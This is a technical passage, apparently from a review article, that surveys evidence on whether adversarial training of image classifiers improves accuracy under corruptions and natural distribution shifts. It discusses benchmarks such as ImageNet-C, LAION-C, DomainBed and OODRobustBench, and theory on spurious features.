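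Wang and colleagues' own method trains three copies of the network, one on clean images, one on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and one on $\ell_2$ perturbations. It keeps a running average of their weights and periodically resets all three copies to that average. The method scored 77.76% on CIFAR-10-C and 49.07% on CIFAR-100-C, a similar test with 100 classes, where ordinary adversarial training scored 41.44%. Without the $\ell_2$ copy, it still scored 77.67% on CIFAR-10-C. Both versions were also about 4 to 5 points more accurate on clean images than ordinary adversarial training, which fits Kireev's view that losing accuracy on clean images limits accuracy on corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues give no score for standard training, so their comparison does not show whether any of these methods improves on it.

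Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did include that baseline in 2026. Their better search for the worst case turned the loss of 2 points into a gain of 1.3, still much less than Kireev and colleagues gained by reducing the radius.

### Are the corruptions still new to the model?

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model trained on web-scale data can cope with corruptions it did not see in training. They searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions.

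They built a replacement with six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
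- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five intensities. The pictures come from the ImageNet validation set and fall into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Each class has 273 pictures, and distorting them all gives about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also showed 19 people distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds per picture. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Random guessing would score about 6%.

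| Model or observer | All distortions | Mosaic | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (best vision model in the results table) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, trained with CLIP's method on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
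| Average human | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 29.1 |

The best models now do better than people overall, though people still do better on mosaics and glitches. Models may reach their scores differently from people. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the background that is still visible.

To check that the task was solvable, they trained the ViT-H model further on ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. This also shows how much a model can gain from training on a distortion before being tested on it, which is the reason for doubting ImageNet-C scores.

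The evidence that the new distortions are unfamiliar is less direct. Li and colleagues point to the low scores, but a picture can also be hard because little of the object is visible. Comparing the statistics of image features gives better evidence. By a standard measure, LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a distance of about 70 compared with about 40.

This criticism of ImageNet-C hardly affects the experiments by Ford, Rusak and Kireev, whose networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It matters when someone compares those networks with a model trained on web data, or takes such a model's high ImageNet-C score as proof that it can handle new kinds of damage. The main results table for LAION-C includes no adversarially trained network, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training helps with LAION-C's distortions. Robustness to noise is weak evidence that it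 would, because stickers and mosaics replace patches of a picture with parts of other photographs.

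## Does it help when the data change naturally?

A *natural shift* involves unaltered pictures that someone took or drew under different conditions from the training data. They can differ in camera, composition, lighting and style at once. Natural shifts are harder to study than image filters, partly because a more accurate network tends to do better on every test set, shifted or not. A training method can therefore look robust when it has only made the network more accurate in general.

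### Accuracy beyond what the trend predicts

*Effective robustness* corrects for this. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took 78 networks with standard training on ImageNet and compared their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. The results lay close to a line, so ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $a$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

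$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose two networks both score 80% on ordinary photographs, and the line predicts 70% on shifted ones. If the first scores 70% on the shifted photographs and the second 74%, their effective robustness is 0 and 4 percentage points.

The line is straight only when each accuracy $a$ is plotted as $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If the slope is 1, a shift multiplies every network's odds by the same constant. For example, a drop from 80% to 70% accuracy lowers the odds from 4 to 2.33, which multiplies them by 0.583. The same factor lowers the odds for a network with 60% ordinary accuracy from 1.5 to 0.875, so its predicted accuracy is 46.7%.

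A method can have high effective robustness while making the network worse. If adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy from 80% to 60% and shifted accuracy from 70% to 55%, effective robustness is 8.3 points, because 55% is well above the predicted 46.7%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method, which is −15 points in this example. They consider a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

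### How adversarially trained networks placed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 conditions. Of these networks, 86 used a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 had much more training data than ImageNet provides. On newly collected photographs, most robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness.

Adversarial training looked better on video. One test counts a network as wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen one, which is similar to a worst-case perturbation. On two video collections, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 and 3.9 points of effective robustness. Their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the standard network still usually did better.

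The most favourable result comes from ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A network with PGD training and added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. If the original network was on the trend line, 17 of the 22.7 points arise only because the new network's lower ordinary accuracy lowers its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R. The other 5.7 are a real gain, though the denoising layers may account for some of it. AdvProp, which normalises clean and adversarial images separately, reached 57.8%, the highest accuracy of any network without extra data.

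The theorem by Yi and colleagues does not cover images this far from the training data. Adversarial training plausibly helps with paintings and cartoons because it makes a network rely less on fine texture, which they often lack. Newly collected photographs still have that texture, so relying on it less brings no benefit.

On those photographs, only training on much more data helped with any regularity, and the gains were small. In the best case, training on 300 million extra images reduced a network's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23.

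### Do synthetic tests predict natural ones?

Taori and colleagues also asked whether networks that resist corruptions or attacks have more effective robustness on natural data. The table gives the correlations across the networks that use a robustness method or extra data, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no agreement.

| Natural test set | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
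|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.61, accounts for only 37% of the variation between networks, so someone choosing a network for new photographs would learn little from its ImageNet-C score.

These correlations are weaker evidence about the training method itself, because the networks also differ in size, architecture and data. In *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022), for example, a larger training set of digits raised both resistance to attack and accuracy on other digit sets, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on brightened or blurred pictures was among the better predictors of effective robustness on new datasets, but training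 on such pictures produced little of it.

A weak correlation does not rule out a benefit, since other differences between networks can hide it. Testing for a benefit requires training the same network with and without worst-case perturbations while keeping everything else fixed.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to make this kind of controlled comparison. Its first release covered nine algorithms, including standard training, and seven datasets. For each dataset, the protocol holds out each domain in turn and trains on the others. Each algorithm gets 20 random choices of settings, and the whole study runs three times with new random choices. Except on the MNIST datasets, every algorithm starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and uses the same crops, flips and colour changes. The study required training 45,900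 networks.

Under these conditions, standard training averaged 67.0%. The best algorithm, which matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, averaged 67.2%. On PACS, standard training reached 85.7%, higher than the best published result of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain the improvement. They add that other methods might also improve with these changes.

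None of the nine algorithms perturbs inputs adversarially, so DomainBed's original results don't directly measure the effect of worst-case perturbations. But they show how easily a weak baseline can make a method look good, as in the street-scene experiment of Volpi and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues later ran adversarial training in DomainBed, the average gain was 0.1 points.

### Choosing settings without the target

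Adversarial training requires choosing a perturbation radius, and the best radius depends on the unseen target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They compared three rules, applying each to the same trained networks where possible. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data used to choose the settings | Standard training | Best other algorithm | Standard training on Colored MNIST |
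|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the source domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| A whole held-out source domain | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 |
| Examples from the target domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 |

Held-out source examples are a good guide to how much perturbation to use if the target resembles the source. But they favor too little, because perturbations usually lower accuracy on ordinary examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Kireev and colleagues, someone who looked only at clean images would have chosen no perturbation and missed a gain of nearly 9 points on corrupted ones.

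Holding out a whole domain comes closer to the real task, but it assumes that the source domains and the target are drawn from the same larger population of domains. It also needs at least two source domains and an extra training run for each. In DomainBed, it did worse than the simpler rule. Standard training lost 3.2 points, but about 2.5 of those came from Colored MNIST.

Choosing a model with target examples breaks the premise that the target is unseen, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods. It does show how much the selection rule can matter. On Colored MNIST, the invariant risk minimisation algorithm scored 36.3%, 51.8% or 70.2%, depending only on the rule. These differences are far larger than most gains reported in papers on new methods.

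Source accuracy is still often informative. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), it was the best predictor of target accuracy among the measures that need only ordinary data, though accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted it even better. But Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases where networks with higher source accuracy did worse on the target. In such cases, choosing by source accuracy would reject the best networks. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), one likely cause is that the validation data contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

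Unlabelled pictures from the target domain might not solve the problem. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting a network's accuracy from such pictures, using 1,444 networks and 29 datasets. Most of the methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but failed on natural shifts.

### Made-up targets

With a single source domain there is no second domain to hold out, and some recent methods construct a substitute. The method of Heidari and colleagues, which builds surrogate domains from groups of image edits, divides training into two levels. The inner level trains the classifier on the source images with the loss

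$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities for $x$. The second term penalises the largest change in the prediction that a small perturbation can cause. The outer level then adjusts the part of the model that recognises domains, so as to lower the classifier's loss on the surrogate domains. The edited pictures do the job of a held-out domain, though only for that part of the model.

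This method averages 82.7% on the four digit sets, and 79.2% without the worst-case term. This is better evidence for worst-case perturbations than most comparisons provide, because the two versions use the same edits and differ only in that term. However, Heidari and colleagues chose the values of $\lambda$ and other settings that did best on SYN, one of the four targets. With PACS photographs as the source, the full method reaches 65.3% and AdvST reaches 64.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs on the individual target domains.

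A written description can also stand in for target data. In *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, Heidari and Guo (2025) use only the name of the target domain, such as "Art Painting". CLIP's text encoder turns the name into a vector. Training shifts the features of each batch so that their mean equals this vector, then keeps only the directions in which the shifted features vary most. Another loss term pulls the network's features towards those of CLIP's image encoder.

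With photographs as the source, this method averages 30.0% on DomainNet, compared with 27.1% for AdvST. On PACS it averages 60.3%, the best result in the paper's comparison, but that comparison leaves out AdvST, which averages 64.1%. Without the term that copies CLIP's image features, accuracy on PACS falls to 55.8%. The main ablations do not include a wrong description, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the name and how much from CLIP, whose training data already included many paintings and sketches.

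Neither method uses its substitute target to choose the perturbation radius, although a builder could. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using extra corruptions that resembled the ones in the test, but for a natural shift, nobody knows in advance which edits will resemble the target.

### Does resistance to attack survive a shift?

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark with a similar name to those above, addresses a different question. It tests whether networks' resistance to attacks holds up on shifted images, since a network can label such images well and still fail when they are attacked. The study attacked shifted images on 706 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, using 15 common corruptions and eight natural test sets, for a total of 23 shifts.

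The next table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. The attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The second row shows the faster LPIPS training by Kireev and colleagues, and CARD-Deck is a leading method for common corruptions.

| Training method | Ordinary | Ordinary, attacked | Shifted | Shifted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4 | 49.4 | 64.6 | 30.2 |
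| Relaxed LPIPS training | 94.7 | 0.1 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 |

The two methods with the best accuracy on shifted pictures have almost no resistance to these attacks. The networks differ in architecture, so the table is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that accuracy on shifted pictures doesn't require resistance to attack.

Resistance to attack itself falls when the data shift. Across the 23 shifts, average accuracy on attacked images dropped by 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with an $\ell_\infty$ radius, 20 points for those trained with an $\ell_2$ radius, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. For ImageNet networks, 10 more points of resistance on ordinary images brought only about 1 more point on foggy ones. If the overall trend continued, an ImageNet network with perfect resistance on ordinary images would still label only 43% of attacked,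 shifted images correctly. This is a long extrapolation, since no existing network comes close to perfect resistance.

### Features for new tasks

Adversarial training has worked better when the builders have labelled data from the new task. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet with and without worst-case perturbations and reused them for 12 other classification tasks. In one set of tests, they froze each network and trained only a new linear classifier on its features. In another, they continued training the whole network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

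| Task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, adversarial | Full training, standard | Full training, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 |

With frozen features, adversarial training improved average accuracy by about 5 points, but more than half of that gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. With full training, the gain was less than 1 point. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet, so their features must have some other advantage. Salman and colleagues suggest that these features are closer to the ones people use, but they leave the explanation open.

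The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and roughly ten times smaller for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues explain this variation with an example in which two classes differ in one pixel by an amount $\delta$. A network trained to ignore changes larger than $\delta$ will miss the difference. Enlarging the tiny CIFAR images to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, which makes the differences between classes large enough for a network trained with a large radius to detect. When the researchers shrank the images of all 12 tasks to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the effect of the radius became much more similar across tasks.

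These results do not carry over directly to an unseen domain. Every test used labelled examples from the new task to train the classifier, and Salman and colleagues also chose the radius separately for each task. The features may contain the right information, but the final layer cannot be trained to use it in the new domain without labels from that domain.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Developers now often start from a model such as CLIP, which can classify pictures from class names without further training. CLIP handles many natural shifts well but has almost no resistance to attack. In *R-TPT* (2025), a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 labels only 0.1% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned CLIP on worst-case perturbations, and their results also show how such training affects a model that already handles new domains.

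The following figures, from *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), are percentage accuracies on unattacked images. TeCoA, PMG and FARE are adversarial fine-tuning methods, each applied to CLIP using Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Model | Radius | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 59.7 | 85.1 | 57.2 |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 34.9 | 64.6 | 35.9 |
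| TeCoA | 4/255 | 27.8 | 65.2 | 36.3 |
| PMG | 1/255 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 40.3 |
| PMG | 4/255 | 28.5 | 71.5 | 41.5 |
| FARE | 1/255 | 48.8 | 74.5 | 46.7 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 40.5 | 78.5 | 47.4 |

Every fine-tuned version is less accurate than the original on all three test sets. The perturbations may not cause the whole loss, because ordinary fine-tuning can also make CLIP less robust to new data. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes earlier work that reduced this problem by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The table has no row for fine-tuning on unaltered images, which would separate the two effects.

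Comparing the two radii shows the effect of the perturbations more clearly. For all three methods, the larger radius lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 7 to 8 points and slightly raises it on both CIFAR datasets. This fits Salman's finding that small images that have been enlarged tolerate a larger radius. But all three test sets contain ordinary photographs, so a loss on them doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss on paintings or sketches, where adversarial training had its best results.

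*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which compares 55 ImageNet models, also found that within the same architecture there is a trade-off between resistance to attack and robustness to natural changes. Pretraining on more data improved natural robustness.

Effective robustness is an unreliable measure of how much extra training data helps when the models being compared have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but less robust when a YFCC test set replaced it. When Shi and colleagues accounted for accuracy on both test sets, much of CLIP's apparent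 advantage disappeared.

Plain accuracy avoids this problem, and by that measure broad training data does much better on renditions. A large CLIP model scores 87.8% on ImageNet-R in *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), 30 points more than AdvProp, the best network without extra data in Taori's tests. An unknown share of that lead comes from CLIP's architecture and size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ruled out those factors by changing only the mix of training images. Including renditions raised CLIP's accuracy on such images by 23 points, about four times the 5.7 points that PGD training with denoising layers gained on ImageNet-R.

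## When does it make distribution shift worse?

Adversarial training can lower accuracy in a new domain when the source data contain a correlation that no longer holds there. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features. An attacker with a fixed budget does less damage to a model that spreads its weight over many features, so using spurious features alongside core ones can lower the worst-case loss. This is surprising because a common explanation for adversarial examples is that networks rely on spurious features, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce that reliance.

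### Linear regression under attack

Moayeri and colleagues derive the worst-case loss for linear regression. The label is $Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$, where $\theta^*$ gives weight only to core features and $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. If a model has weights $\theta$, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_p$ radius $\varepsilon$ pushes each prediction further from its label by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Averaging the squared error over the data gives

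$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big] \;=\; c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)+\sigma_w^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error, $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. The constant $c_1$ appears because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian error is $c_1$ times its standard deviation. When $\varepsilon=0$, the formula reduces to $\sigma_\theta^2$.

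If two models have the same ordinary error, only the penalty norm $\|\theta\|_q$ distinguishes them. The norm is the length of the weight vector for an $\ell_2$ attack, the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the largest absolute weight for an $\ell_1$ attack.

### A core feature and its copy

Suppose the label is a core feature $x_1$ plus a little noise, and a spurious feature $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then predict equally well on that data, so minimizing the standard training loss doesn't favor either.

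An $\ell_2$ attacker with a radius of 0.5 can move $x_1$ alone and shift the first model's prediction by 0.5. The best attack on the second model moves both features by 0.354 and shifts the prediction by 0.354. The penalty norm falls from 1 to 0.71, and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the worst-case loss falls from 0.340 to 0.191. Using only the copy would not help, because the attacker would move $x_2$ instead.

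An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move both features by the full 0.5, so spreading the weight across them doesn't help, and the penalty norm stays at 1. But if the copy is three times as large as the original, the model can give it a third of the weight, and the same perturbation has a third of the effect. The table compares the options, and its last column shows the prediction for an input with $x_1=1$ after the copy has changed sign in a new domain.

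| Size of the copy | Weights | $\ell_2$ penalty norm | $\ell_\infty$ penalty norm | Prediction after the sign change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as $x_1$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Three times $x_1$ | (0.5, 0.17) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Three times $x_1$ | (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |

When the two features have equal scales, the model that spreads its weight across both predicts zero for every input in the new domain. When the other feature is a larger copy of the core feature, the model with the lowest $\ell_\infty$ penalty ignores the core feature and predicts the exact opposite of the right answer.

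An imperfect copy can also draw weight under the attack. Suppose the copy is the same size as $x_1$ but has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The weights (0.5, 0.5) now double the ordinary squared error, from 0.01 to 0.02, so standard training with enough data would choose (1, 0). Under the $\ell_2$ attack, however, (0.5, 0.5) still has the lower loss, 0.225 compared with 0.340 for (1, 0). In this example, any positive $\ell_2$ radius moves some weight to the copy, because moving a small amount lowers the penalty norm but hardly affects the ordinary error.

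Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a similar problem with two core and three spurious features. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the spurious share of the squared weights grew with the radius. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, it levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which would be 60% here. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model used the spurious features only when their scale was larger than that of the core features.

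Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Inequality phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* that a few features dominate the predictions of models trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. This also fits the calculation, because a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights does not reward spreading weight across features.

To simulate a new domain, Moayeri and colleagues randomly altered the relationship between the core and spurious features. Models that could use every feature always degraded more than models restricted to the core features, even where they had performed better on the original data. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an object and its background roughly do. It does not cover a spurious colour on the object itself, and it describes the best weights for unlimited data rather than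 the weights that training finds from a finite sample.

### Twenty networks and five datasets

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard networks with twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had released. The twenty included a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five $\ell_2$ radii, from 0.25 to 5, and five $\ell_\infty$ radii, from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

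Two of the datasets paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. In one version, each object's background comes from another picture of the same class, and in a second version it comes from a picture of a random class. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. It was 6 to 14 percentage points for the ordinary ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, so all of them relied on backgrounds to some extent.

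The other dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds to be classified as land birds or water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new final layer on this task, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

| Networks with a larger gap than standard training | $\ell_2$ perturbations | $\ell_\infty$ perturbations |
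|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The results for $\ell_2$ training agree well with the theory, and the gaps generally grew with the radius. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 5. For $\ell_\infty$ training, the counts are close to what chance would produce. The ten networks in each cell are five versions of each of two architectures, so they are also not independent.

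Two further datasets use noise to find out which part of a picture a network depends on. RIVAL10 has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with the outline of each object marked. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, who built it, add noise either to the background or to the object. If the resulting accuracies are $a_{\text{bg}}$ and $a_{\text{fg}}$, with mean $\bar a$, the *relative foreground sensitivity* is

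$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that mean accuracy, so the score can be used to compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. For example, a network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group in that study. The result does not depend on noise, because these networks also lost the most accuracy when plain grey replaced the background, along with networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels.

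Salient ImageNet-1M extends the idea to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using regions that human judges classed as core or spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training lowered the equivalent score for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Architecture made a larger difference, with convolutional networks averaging 0.41 and transformers 0.23.

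Across the twenty networks, larger $\ell_2$ radii lowered the scores on both datasets. Training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered the score on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale with 1,000 similar classes, because changing a background slightly is enough to make it suit another class. Their theory predicts that $\ell_\infty$ training does no harm in that case, but they did not measure the features' scale.

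### Does the harm appear only when a correlation breaks?

The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks, but the same ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect object and background alike, stayed roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

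The claim that adversarial training hurts only when objects appear against unusual backgrounds is too strong. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, accuracy in fog collapsed after adversarial training, by far more than the lower ordinary accuracy can explain, even though fog leaves every object in front of its usual background. The ImageNet-C results used to support the claim cover noise, blur and digital effects but leave out the weather corruptions, which include fog.

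The ratio is also an imperfect correction because, on the usual trend for effective robustness, less accurate networks keep a smaller share of their accuracy after a shift, even without adversarial training. Some of the decline on ObjectNet may therefore come from lower accuracy alone. The ratio for ImageNet-C didn't fall in the same way, but adversarial training tends to help with noise, blur and compression. The tests with swapped backgrounds are better evidence for the mechanism because they keep the objects the same, while ObjectNet changes both the viewpoint and the background.

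### Spurious features as protection

If spurious features protect against attacks, strengthening a spurious correlation should make a network harder to attack, provided the correlation still holds at test time. Moayeri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by tinting most images red in five classes and green in the other five. They varied the proportion of images with their class's usual tint and trained each network in the standard way. Networks trained on stronger correlations were more accurate under attack, and the difference in accuracy was up to four times as large as on unattacked images.

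The size of the tint probably explains this result. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of that. The experiment is artificial, but a version with ImageNet-9 backgrounds gave similar results. Other spurious features may still make networks easier to attack, especially faint ones that a small perturbation can erase.

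A perturbation can also weaken the core feature directly. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study attacks on the object itself, such as darkening a bird but not its background. In their linear model, the two classes are a distance $r$ apart along the core feature, and there are fewer training examples than features. Adversarial training with radius $\varepsilon$ reduces the separation to $r-2\varepsilon$, which shrinks the classifier's weight on the core feature. With $r=12$ and $\varepsilon=4.5$, only a quarter of the separation remains, so accidental differences between the few training examples influence the classifier more.

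On a version of Waterbirds with 20 training images, training on worst-case perturbations increased the error it was meant to reduce, the error on attacked images. It helped when there was enough training data, and for lighting changes the turning point was around 200 images. These experiments tested attacks rather than new domains, but they add a reason for caution when the source domain is small.

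### When $\ell_\infty$ perturbations help

In a few tests with wider networks, Moayeri and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ training reduced reliance on spurious features, a result their theory does not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which this can happen.

The model has two labels, 1 and −1, and two features. The core feature is Gaussian, and its mean has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label with probability $\zeta$ and the opposite sign otherwise. A feature is easier to separate when its two means are further apart relative to the noise. The test data are balanced, so the spurious feature does not help predict the label.

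Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations and the model keep changing together. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with two stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original data.
2. Perturb every training example once against that classifier, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

They solve for the best classifier at each stage and compare the classifiers' accuracy on the balanced data. When the spurious feature is easier to separate and the correlation is strong, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can lower accuracy. But $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can raise accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. They found no consistent improvement from $\ell_2$ perturbations.

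Roughly, this happens because an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation moves both features by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong label, which removes a larger share of the weaker average signal. The core feature's average signal is its mean, $\mu_1$, while the spurious feature's is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ because that feature sometimes points towards the wrong label. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Core mean $\mu_1$ | Spurious mean $\mu_2$ | $\zeta$ | Average spurious signal | Core signal lost | Spurious signal lost |
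|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5% | 11% |

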